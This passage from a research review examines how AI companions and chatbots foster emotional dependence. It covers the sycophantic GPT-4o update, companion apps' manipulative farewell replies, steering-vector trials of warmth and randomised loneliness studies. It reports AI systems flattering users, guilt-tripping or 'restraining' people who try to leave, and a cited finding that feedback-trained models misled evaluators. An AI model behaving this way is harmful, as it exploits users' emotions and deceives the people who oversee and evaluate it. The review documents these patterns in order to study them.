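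How often this happens in real products is unknown. Williams and colleagues used simulated users, and argue only that a small minority of real people plausibly give ratings like these. Their experiment also treats dependence only as a cause, since some simulated users were overly dependent from the start and none could become more so. The researchers found the same pattern in other models, including one with 27 billion parameters, more than three times the size of the original. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions. Nobody seems to have directly replicated the experiment since. The closest later work may be *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), which studies how misaligned behaviour can emerge when models compete for audiences.

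### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered people, and according to OpenAI it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. When one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the system prompt that Sunday night and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

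In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the model's sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account a few days later, the company explained that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This is the company's early assessment of its own mistake, and it does not name a single cause. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report a simpler conclusion inside the company, that it had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

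Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in a live comparison liked it. The launch process included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users were also more likely to return daily to the winning version, known internally as HH. By then, the rate of return had become an important measure of success. The team in charge of ChatGPT's tone had complained that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going. The episode falls somewhere between an accident of training and deliberate engagement design. There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI set out to make people dependent, but the company had a measure that could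 reward dependence, and it put that measure ahead of its own staff's judgment.

User ratings had also shaped GPT-4o well before April. *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI trained the model heavily on head-to-head comparisons, which ChatGPT showed to users millions of times a day. Early versions trained this way improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning, but they were popular, and engineers kept using the method in later updates despite warnings from some staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and these included the version that OpenAI restored in April.

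### Features meant to keep people talking

Companion apps have more direct reasons to prolong conversations. They make money from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases, all of which bring in more when people stay longer or keep coming back. According to Knox and colleagues, the developers of XiaoIce, a popular companion chatbot, explicitly optimised it for engagement. Companies can also put part of an existing relationship behind a subscription. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote online that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal thoughts.

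Other features work by making the software seem to need something. A notification might tell Owen that his companion has been thinking about him, which is harder to ignore than a plain reminder. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* summarises an argument by the psychologist Julian De Freitas that companions seem both to give care and to need it, so users come to feel responsible for them. Knox and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more likely to leave a small robot switched on if it had fearfully objected to being turned off.

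The best evidence on such tactics concerns what happens when people try to end a conversation. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first found that people said goodbye to chatbots in between 11% and 23% of conversations across three datasets, and more often in longer ones. The researchers then tested six popular apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played a user who exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. Two of the researchers classified the companions' final replies as manipulative or not.

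Across five of the apps, 37% of replies were manipulative. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies. This shows that a companion can let users leave without manipulating them, though one app can't prove that the business model makes the difference.

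De Freitas and colleagues next tested five of the tactics on 1,161 adults. Each person chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye as instructed, and received either an ordinary goodbye or a manipulative reply. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the farewell | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average number of further messages in the experiment |
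|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | – | 0.23 |
| Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 |
| Implies that leaving will hurt the companion | 21% | 0.93 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 20% | 1.46 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 3.60 |
| Restrains the user, for example by grabbing an arm in role-play | 13% | 1.59 |
| Ignores the farewell | 3% | Not tested |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100%, apparently because some replies used more than one tactic. All five tactics kept people longer than an ordinary goodbye did. The most effective was the hint ("before you go, I want to say one more thing"), which raised the average stay from 16 seconds to 98. People stayed out of curiosity, not enjoyment, or, with the pushier messages, because they were annoyed and wanted to answer back. Many were just being polite. In a sample of conversations where people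 kept writing, three quarters repeated that they were leaving.

A second experiment, with 1,160 people, found that the hint worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation, so it doesn't seem to require much of a bond with the companion. Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), a later summary of the research, adds that curiosity kept people in the conversation for less time if they noticed the intent to manipulate them.

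Competition between apps might drive out the crudest of these tactics but not the most effective one, the hint. De Freitas and colleagues showed another 1,137 people one of these exchanges from a fictional app and asked whether they would stop using it. On a 100-point scale, the average intention to quit was 46 after a neutral goodbye, 74 after the restraining message and 70 after the one about being hurt. After the hint it was 43, about the same as after the neutral goodbye.

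None of this measured dependence. The participants had just met the chatbot and said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so staying another 80 seconds is very different from Dana's four deletions. A companion that delays its user every night for a year might have a much larger effect, or the user might learn to ignore it. De Freitas and colleagues leave the effects of repeated exposure to future research.

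### Where the clinginess comes from

De Freitas and colleagues also leave open why the apps in the farewell study behave this way, suggesting that the cause could be optimisation of the model, instructions from developers or a side effect of fine-tuning. Knox and colleagues propose a wider range of causes for what they call high attachment anxiety in companions. Models may learn possessiveness from jealous lovers in fiction and online posts. Rewards for engagement may strengthen it, and designers who want a believable character may leave it in. Short product cycles give designers little time to see how a relationship develops over months. Some users ask for possessiveness, and Character.ai has offered a character called "possessive boyfriend".

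That last possibility affects how to read the farewell figures. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and Character.ai advertises that users create its characters, so some of the arm-grabbing may come from people who enjoy melodrama. The two most common tactics also kept people for the shortest time. If companies had carefully tuned these replies to hold users, hints, which kept people longer, would probably have been more common. This is weak evidence, since paid participants may not react as regular users do, but the pattern fits a model imitating needy people at least as well as it fits a deliberate scheme.

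Developers could find out which cause is responsible by testing each one separately. If the behaviour comes from pretraining, it should appear before any training on approval. If a system prompt causes it, it should fade when the company rewrites the prompt. If rewards cause it, it should grow as training goes on. Outsiders usually can't run these tests because they don't have the earlier versions of the model or the prompts.

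Knox and colleagues suggest other reasons why a companion might never end a relationship. Software doesn't age, companies profit from keeping customers, and designers have no accepted norms for how such a relationship should end. They also blame designs that serve only a person's immediate wishes, which they compare to handing a cigarette to someone who wants one now but also wants to quit. By that standard, an app that welcomes Dana back each time she reinstalls it fails her, even though it gives her what she wants at that moment. Knox and colleagues propose that companions encourage users to spend time with other people, with lines such as "Enjoy your time with friends! I'll be here when you get back."

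### Training against reliance

Developers can fairly answer that they also train models to avoid this. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, included a rule against sycophancy even before the April update. Fortune quotes its reasoning that sycophancy "erodes trust" and that an assistant is there to help people, not to flatter them. The updated model was sycophantic anyway, so a written aim does not guarantee what the rewards will produce. OpenAI admitted afterwards that it had not yet made its research on emotional reliance part of its pre-release checks. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's personality block a launch.

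GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was less validating than earlier models and pushed back more against delusions. ChatGPT also began suggesting breaks during long sessions, and Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a warning that OpenAI added to discourage overuse. Fortune (2026) reported that by the time OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, its newer GPT-5.2 had guardrails meant to discourage the kind of relationships people had formed with GPT-4o. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, an MIT lab found that GPT-5 did much better in simulated mental health crises but still did poorly when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

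These improvements are open to the same objection as the evidence against companies. A sycophancy score measures what a model writes, and OpenAI could halve the flattery without making anyone less dependent. Some developers have started to measure both what models write and how it affects people. Google published tests of harmful manipulation with its Gemini 3 Pro model, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) extends them. It records separately how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether people's beliefs and behaviour change. Those experiments cover public policy, finance and health, but not companionship.

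Companies also train for qualities that have the opposite effect. Ibrahim and colleagues note that OpenAI wants its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", while Anthropic wants a "warm relationship" with users. Commercial pressure also continued after the April rollback. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. That December, according to Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, Altman called for "better use of user signals".

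## Experiments that change the model's behaviour

People normally choose their own companions. Someone who is terrified of being left might pick an app whose characters promise never to leave, and if she becomes dependent, nobody can tell whether the promises or her fear caused it. In a randomised experiment, researchers randomly assign people to different versions of a chatbot, so each version gets about the same share of lonely people, anxious people and people going through a divorce. Random assignment also tends to balance traits that nobody thought to measure. If one group ends up more attached than another, the cause is either the chatbot's behaviour or luck, and statistical tests estimate how often luck alone would produce a gap at least that large.

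Experiments that change the model's behaviour are the cleanest test of the design explanation, because everyone uses a chatbot and only its behaviour differs. But they sacrifice realism. Researchers can't set out to make people ill, so they keep the experiments short and measure early signs of dependence, such as sadness when the conversations end or a wish to come back. They also pay participants, few of whom were looking for a companion.

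### A dial for closeness

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied the strength of relationship-seeking behaviour in Llama-3.1-70B, much as a pharmacologist varies the dose of a drug. Llama-3.1-70B is a Meta model that anyone can download and alter. Each of its layers represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations, and changing them changes what the model writes next. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations at one layer, in this case the 31st.

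To find the right numbers, the researchers had language models write roughly 16,000 training examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with one that avoided closeness. In the relationship-seeking replies, the AI joked, expressed emotion, claimed to have lived through things, confided in the user or showed a personal stake in the user's life. Training then adjusted the vector until adding it made these replies more likely and the others less likely, while subtracting it did the opposite. If the activations are *a* and the vector is *v*, the altered model uses *a* + λ*v*, where λ is the dose. The trial used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, with 0 leaving the model as Meta released it.

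A system prompt such as "be warm" would have been easier than steering, but users can talk a prompted chatbot out of its personality. In a test with simulated users who asked for a different style halfway through, prompted models moved by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while strongly steered models moved by less than 0.25. The unsteered Llama changed as easily as the prompted models did, so the main analysis leaves it out and compares the two warm settings with the two cold ones. The results below therefore compare a warm chatbot with a deliberately cold one, which is a wider gap than between a warm chatbot and an ordinary one.

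A preliminary study with 297 people confirmed that the model seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, and stayed coherent. Its scores on most tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding also stayed about the same, but its sycophancy on a standard test rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. The trial used a somewhat narrower range of λ. Ibrahim and colleagues had found the same link between warmth and agreement when they retrained models. Participants with a warm chatbot therefore also had a more agreeable one, and the trial can't show whether they responded to the warmth or the agreement.

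The main trial enrolled 2,028 adults, recruited to match the UK census on age, gender and race. A third had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general assistants. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of the five doses, a topic area (their emotional life or debates about UK policy) and a chatbot with or without memory of earlier sessions. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of those who had at least one conversation, 91% reached the last session, and dropout did not differ between versions. Another 1,506 people from the same pool had a single session and answered a follow-up survey after a month without the chatbot.

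### Wanting and liking

Kirk and colleagues based the trial on a distinction from addiction research between liking, the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, the drive to seek it out. The two usually go together, but people can keep wanting something they no longer much enjoy, as Dana does with her app. If a chatbot's manner can separate wanting from liking in ordinary people, the design explanation is supported by a mechanism as well as a correlation.

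Participants rated the chatbot after each conversation, answered questions about attachment every Friday, and reported their wider beliefs about AI at the end. All these answers were on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Warm chatbots minus cold ones, in points |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.40 |
| Likeable | +5.44 |
| Helpful | +0.22 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.34 |
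| Separation distress | +6.04 |
| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.71 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.83 |
| Seeing the chatbot as more like a friend than a tool | +14.48 |
| Impression that AI is conscious | +11.01 |
| Belief that AI really is conscious or has feelings | +4.93 |

The averages don't show that engagement with the warm chatbots fell by 0.17 points per session as the novelty wore off, while engagement with the cold ones rose by 0.19. As a result, the warm chatbots' advantage shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth. People felt less understood as the month went on, and this decline was faster with warmer chatbots. Yet separation distress, or sadness at stopping, rose by 1.92 points a week on average, again faster with warmer chatbots.

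Kirk and colleagues were looking for this pattern, but it is weaker than it sounds. They measured separation distress with one statement, "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement rose in every group, including among people with cold chatbots, who were coming to like them more. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot and a job that paid £12 an hour. The pay can't explain the gap between versions, since everyone got the same. But the part of the rise due to the chatbot's manner is small, at 0.61 points a week for each unit of λ. The warm and cold groups were 1.5 units apart on average, so the gap between them widened by a little under one point a week.

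The trial also tested behaviour. At the end, participants learned that the servers would shut down, and could either finish immediately or spend some of their own time saying goodbye. Forty-four percent said goodbye. They averaged 65.6 on separation distress, compared with 35.9 for those who left, so the choice reflects something like attachment. Moderately warm chatbots got the most goodbyes, but the coldest one also got so many that warm and cold chatbots did not differ significantly overall. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions, perhaps because some had hoped it would become warmer at the end.

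The result for future companionship is more convincing because the analysis controlled for people's intentions before the trial. The effect also depended on repeated sessions. In the group with only one session, a warm chatbot made no significant difference to people's intentions a month later (+1.29 points). Discussing emotional topics for four weeks raised the intention by 7.50 points, slightly more than a warm chatbot did.

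The last three rows of the table matter for non-experimental research. Surveys often treat seeing a chatbot as a friend, or as conscious, as a user trait that helps to explain dependence. In this trial, the groups of users were alike on average, and the chatbot's manner changed what they believed about it. A survey that first measures anthropomorphism after months of use may therefore be recording an effect of the product.

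Memory, by contrast, made little difference. People noticed it, rating the chatbot 83.6 out of 100 for remembering earlier conversations when it had a memory and 33.0 when it didn't. They saw the version with memory as slightly more of a friend, but memory mostly had no effect on attachment and didn't change how engaging they found the chatbot. Even when the chatbot had no memory, people rated its memory 13.2 points higher if it was warm. Twenty short conversations may be too few for a shared history to matter as it does to someone who has confided in the same companion for three years.

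### The most attractive dose

Engagement, attachment, the sense of friendship and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a moderate dose of warmth (0.5) and were lower at 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this drop to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people feel at a robot that looks almost human, and suggest that claims of lived experience and heavy displays of emotion put people off. By contrast, larger doses of addictive substances usually make dependence worse.

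A developer who has no interest in attachment, and turns up the warmth only until users' ratings stop improving, will stop near the moderate dose, where attachment is also strongest. Ratings from first conversations, which developers commonly use in training, would push in the same direction because the warm chatbots had their largest advantage in those conversations.

To measure relationship-seeking in existing models, the researchers gave 100 test prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and had GPT-4.1 score each reply from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year. The median model from 2025 matched the steered Llama at λ = 0.28, which Kirk and colleagues describe as closest to the dose with the greatest impact, 0.5. That is the nearest of the five doses, but 0.28 is almost midway between 0 and 0.5. The series also ends in 2025, the year OpenAI began making its newer models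 less validating, so the trend may not have continued. The test also scored single replies, which reveal little about how a model behaves with someone who uses it every night.

### No benefit to wellbeing

Before and after the month, participants filled in established questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing. The researchers combined the answers into one score for emotional health and one for social health. Neither score differed significantly between users of warm and cold chatbots. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread around the average). For social health it was 0.04, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10. These intervals rule out all but a very small average effect over four weeks.

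Warm chatbots put people in a slightly better mood immediately after a conversation, by 2.53 points out of 100, but this benefit shrank over the month. People who talked about their emotions finished with slightly worse emotional health than people who talked about policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues suspect that the emotional conversations were more a missed opportunity than a direct harm. People who discussed policy for a month finished with better emotional health than people who had only one session, while those who discussed their feelings finished about the same as the one-session group. However, people were not randomly assigned to the one-session and month-long studies, so this comparison is less reliable than the others.

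These results fall well short of problematic dependence. The trial found a few extra points of sadness, did not test whether anyone had tried and failed to stop, and detected no damage to mood or social life. Its firmest finding is that a chatbot's manner can cause some emotional dependence in ordinary adults. Owen's panic when the service went down would be an extreme case of that dependence, but the trial did not measure the loss of control involved in Dana's four deletions.

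### The number needed to harm

Kirk and colleagues also examined whether wanting and liking diverged within individuals. They estimated whether each person's liking (how engaging and likeable they found the chatbot) and wanting (measured by separation distress) rose or fell over the month. Both rose for 45.2% of participants and both fell for 18.1%. Liking rose while wanting fell for 13.8%. For the remaining 23.0%, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers call signals of dependency formation.

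They then estimated how many more people fitted that last profile because of the warm chatbots, and expressed this as a number needed to harm. In epidemiology, this is the number of people who must be exposed to a risk for one additional person to be affected. It equals 1 divided by the difference in risk between the exposed and unexposed groups. If 25% of exposed people and 20% of unexposed people develop a condition, the difference is 0.05 and the number needed to harm is 20. A smaller number means a more harmful exposure.

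The number was 23 for warm chatbots compared with cold ones, and also 23 for emotional topics compared with policy. It was 11 for people who had both a warm chatbot and emotional topics, compared with people who had neither. The figure for warm chatbots is uncertain. The researchers used a one-sided test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction, and got a p-value of 0.025. The more common two-sided test would give about 0.05, which is the conventional threshold. A rough calculation from the group sizes gives a range from about one extra person in 12 to almost none.

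The effects of warmth and emotional conversation appear simply to add up, and the drop from 23 to 11 is no clear sign that they amplify each other. Two effects of 1/23 sum to about 0.087, or one extra person in 11.5. That is so close to the reported one in 11 that rounding could account for the gap.

Unfortunately, this sum is also a poor test of amplification, because it would come out much the same either way. The figure for warmth is an average over people who discussed emotions and people who discussed policy, so half of those behind it already had both exposures. The same goes for the figure for topics. Two invented sets of risks illustrate the problem:

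| | Cold, policy | Warm, policy | Cold, emotional | Warm, emotional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each exposure adds its own risk | 20.0% | 24.4% | 24.4% | 28.8% |
| Only the combination adds risk | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 28.8% |

In the first row, warmth adds 4.4 percentage points whatever the topic. In the second, it adds nothing in policy debates and 8.8 points in emotional conversations, which also averages 4.4. Both rows therefore give numbers needed to harm of 23, 23 and 11, even though the topic changes the effect of warmth only in the second. Telling them apart requires the risk in each of the four groups. Even those figures would not show whether vulnerable people respond more strongly to warmth, because the topic was part of the experiment and not something users brought with them.

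### How much of the 23% could be noise

The profiles depend only on whether each trend is up or down. Kirk and colleagues checked separately how steep the trends were, but the 23% includes people whose trends were almost flat. Someone whose sadness stayed at 40 for three weeks and rose to 43 in the last week, while her liking fell from 70 to 69, could be placed in the same dependency profile as someone like Dana.

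The 23% of participants whose wanting rose while their liking fell should not be read as a rate of dependence. If each trend were equally likely to go up or down by chance, 25% would fit this profile even if nothing was happening to anyone, slightly more than the reported figure. A closer comparison takes into account that wanting rose for most people. Across the profiles, wanting rose for 68.2% of participants and liking fell for 41.1%, so 28.0% would show both if the two trends were unrelated. The actual share is five points lower because people who came to like the chatbot more also tended to become sadder about losing it. In the trial as a whole, wanting and liking mostly moved together.

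Noise affects warm and cold chatbots alike, so this objection doesn't undermine the comparison between versions. But the comparison has a different weakness, because warm chatbots made a much better first impression and their ratings therefore had further to fall. Even if wanting had risen equally often in both groups, more people in the warm group would have fit the dependency profile, because the novelty wore off for more of them. Some of the one in 23 may be people who were charmed at first and then got used to the chatbot.

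The label also excludes some people it should cover. Someone who enjoys a chatbot more every week and panics when it is unavailable would count as showing "aligned engagement", along with Ruth.

### Voice, topic and a revised result

A second large trial, run jointly by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, varied different features and came to a different conclusion. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, March 2025) describes a four-week experiment with 981 people and more than 300,000 messages. Participants were randomly assigned to one of nine conditions, each combining a mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with a type of conversation (open-ended, personal or non-personal). The experiment measured loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

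That first version reported effects of both voice and topic. For example, voice seemed to protect people from loneliness and dependence compared with text, though less so among heavy users. People still cite these findings, but the current version, retitled *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), no longer reports them. Its abstract reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions on loneliness, socialising, dependence or problematic use. The conditions did change how the chatbot and the users behaved in conversation.

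People who used the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were assigned to. But participants chose how much to use it, so on whether heavy use is harmful, the trial provides only correlational evidence, as a survey would. Growing loneliness may have led people to talk to the chatbot more, or something else, such as a failing marriage, may have increased both. The same limitation applies to the finding that people with more trust in the chatbot, and more social attraction to it, had higher emotional dependence and problematic use. Fang and colleagues class trust and attraction as characteristics of the individual, but the steering trial's results on friendship and consciousness make it plausible that the chatbot produced some of the attraction.

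The two trials agree more than their headlines suggest, since neither found that changing the chatbot's manner affected loneliness. Their results on attachment to the chatbot differ, for several possible reasons.

The most likely explanation for the different results is the size of the change. The MIT trial compared an engaging voice with a neutral one, and the two can deliver much the same words, whereas Kirk and colleagues compared a chatbot that confided in people with one that kept them at a distance. If a chatbot's claims to care matter more than its tone, the MIT trial varied the wrong feature. The measures also differed. A single statement about feeling sad that the week's conversations are over may detect slight attachment that a questionnaire on dependence or problematic use would miss.

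The MIT trial was also smaller, with about 327 people in each of its three modes, while the steering trial compared two groups of about 800. By a standard calculation, a comparison of two groups of 327 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations. With two groups of 800, there is the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.14. The MIT trial could therefore have missed a modest effect, so its result of "no significant effects" does not rule one out.

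The disagreement about topics is harder to explain by numbers alone. Kirk and colleagues found that emotional conversations raised reliance by 8.61 points, three times the effect of warmth, while Fang and colleagues now report no significant effect for personal conversations. The way the steering trial measured reliance may partly explain the difference. It asked people whether they wished they could discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions, and whether they had acted on its advice or used information from it. People who spent the week discussing their jobs and sleep would have had much more advice to act on than people who debated UK policy, regardless of how attached they were to the chatbot.

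### Flattery and the intention to return

Neither trial varied sycophancy separately from warmth. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) did so in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. The paper first showed that sycophancy is common, with eleven leading models endorsing users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. When given posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

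In the first two experiments, people imagined themselves in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, which was closer to real use, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The model had a hidden instruction to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

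After the live conversation, people who had talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves 25% more in the right than people who had talked to the critical one, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the model's competence 8% more and its integrity 9% more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. Many described the sycophantic model as objective or fair. The effects on people's judgment of the dispute were larger in the imagined cases, where they had less at stake and no memories of their own to compare with the model's reply.

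One of the experiments also varied style, giving the same advice in either a warm, human-like tone or a neutral, machine-like one. The tone had no significant effect on whether people intended to return. In the steering trial, sycophancy rose along with warmth. Together, these findings suggest that agreement may account for some of the attachment that Kirk and colleagues attribute to relationship-seeking. But the tone differed only in the wording of a single reply, and in the steering trial, too, a single session with a warm chatbot left no lasting wish for companionship. A month-long trial that varied warmth and agreement separately could settle the question.

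The experiments measured less than the word "dependence" in the title suggests. Any satisfied customer would say they would use a chatbot again, and so would Ruth. Saying so is closer to liking than to wanting, and after one conversation nobody has had time to try to stop.

A further problem, which Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, is that the comparison had no neutral version, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The 13% might therefore reflect people's attraction to flattery or their dislike of being told off. The live experiment makes the second explanation quite plausible. Its critical model had instructions to find the person's behaviour unacceptable whatever the facts, so someone who had behaved well in a quarrel with her sister would have spent eight rounds hearing that she hadn't, and would have had good reason not to go back.

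### Is anyone susceptible?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) concluded in a preprint under the same title that "anyone" can be susceptible to sycophantic AI, though the published paper says "almost anyone". This conclusion directly challenges the vulnerability explanation. The researchers based it on finding that the effects persisted after they controlled for people's age, gender, personality, attitudes to AI and experience with it, and that none of these factors significantly changed how much sycophancy raised trust or the intention to return.

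Random assignment had already made it unlikely that the effect came from differences between the people in each group, and the first finding rules this out. The finding doesn't show that most people were affected, because an average increase of 13% could come from everyone shifting a little or from a minority shifting a lot.

The second finding is more relevant, but experiments of this size are bad at detecting such differences. In the live experiment, sycophancy raised the intention to return by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale (confidence interval 0.33 to 0.88). If a trait divided the participants into two equal halves, and sycophancy raised the intention by 0.89 points in one half and 0.33 in the other, the effect would be more than two and a half times as large in the susceptible half. The experiment would still have had only about an even chance of finding this difference significant,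 because each half contains only 400 people and the comparison involves the uncertainty of both. Correcting for the number of traits tested would lower that chance further.

Sycophancy did affect how some people judged their own conduct more than others. In one experiment, the effect was larger for people who saw the adviser as objective. In another, sycophancy did more to convince people that they were right if they already had a positive attitude to AI. None of the reported traits was loneliness, attachment anxiety or having nobody to confide in. An experiment that leaves these traits out can show that flattery works on a broad population, but not whether lonely people are more susceptible to it.

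## Trials that assign people to use a chatbot

The experiments on model behaviour gave every group some kind of chatbot, so they can't show how participants would have fared without one. To test that, researchers have to randomly assign some people to use a chatbot and others to do something else.

### Short-term relief

In an early study, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) had people talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes. According to Knowledge at Wharton, people who talked to a friendly, empathetic version felt significantly less lonely afterwards, about as much as if they had talked to another person. A helpful version without empathy had a small effect, and a deliberately useless one had none. People who talked to the friendly version every day for a week also reported feeling less lonely.

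But relief right after a conversation may be gone by the next morning. It is also compatible with dependence, since in the I-PACE model relief makes someone like Owen more likely to use the chatbot again. Later trials therefore measured loneliness over several weeks.

### A month of personal conversations in France

In the largest of these trials, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026, *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*) asked half of a sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice. The other half carried on as usual. The trial lasted 28 days and set no minimum length for the conversations. Osmonbekov (2026, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*) puts the sample at 12,365 people.

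The researchers' pre-analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), set out two opposing predictions. Talking to an AI might help people put their worries into words and make them more willing to see friends, or it might make them dwell on their problems and replace human company. The results fitted the second prediction. Compared with the control group, people assigned to talk to an AI became lonelier, more depressed in mood and less satisfied with their lives. They also ate dinner alone more often and, as Osmonbekov reports, spent less time with friends and family.

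The abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size, which could be tiny in such a large trial. The researchers planned for a sample that could reliably detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. Their main loneliness scale adds up three answers, each scored from 1 to 3. If total scores have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, a difference of 0.06 would be equivalent to one person in ten moving up one point on one question. However, the researchers planned to compare everyone as assigned, including people who skipped most of the conversations, so the effect of having the conversations is probably larger than the average effect.

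Fréget and colleagues also planned to compare people who started out lonelier with the rest, using the median from their pilot study as the cut-off. This comparison matters most for the interaction explanation, which predicts a larger effect in the lonelier group. The abstract reports only averages, so it doesn't show whether lonelier people were affected more.

People assigned to talk to an AI rated their conversations as more pleasant than people in the control group rated theirs, so a developer who looked only at those ratings would have seen no problem. Fréget told Osmonbekov that a conversation with an AI may sometimes "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination", leaving someone less inclined to call a friend or go out. But the trial can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of thinking about one's own life every day for a month, so keeping a diary might have led to the same result.

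The trial also didn't measure dependence. The *Questionnaire* has no items on distress without the AI or failed attempts to cut down. Its closest item is how much money people would want for giving up AI for a week, but someone who needs AI for work might also name a high price.

### A peer, a chatbot or a journal

UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a trial by Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues with 296 first-semester university students. Each student spent two weeks on one daily task: texting another first-year student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" called Sam, or writing one sentence in a journal. Only the students who texted another person became less lonely. Chatting with Sam was no better than journaling at reducing loneliness, although students were in a less negative mood after chatting than after journaling.

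Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of warmth can't easily explain the result. Li suggests that students who texted Sam lacked the chance to give something back. Students were more likely to return support when it came from a person. That explanation is plausible, but the human pairs also met in person at the start, as Lila Metko notes in her summary of the study for the newsletter BrainPost. Each student in that group therefore gained an acquaintance on campus, and the trial can't show how much the texting itself helped.

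Dunn cautions that students have many chances to meet people, and that companions might be more useful to isolated groups such as elderly adults. The evidence on older people doesn't settle this. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pools three trials of chatbots and robots, with 190 participants, and finds no significant effect on loneliness, but the confidence interval extends from a very large benefit to a very large harm.

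### Replika or Wordle

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. All 21 days were completed by 155 people. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (a scale covering friendships, support and belonging) or in how much they thought the activity had affected their relationships.

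This result may not contradict the French trial. The Replika trial had just under 80 people in each group, which gives a simple comparison an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations. The French researchers could detect an effect several times smaller, so Replika may have made people slightly lonelier without the smaller trial showing it.

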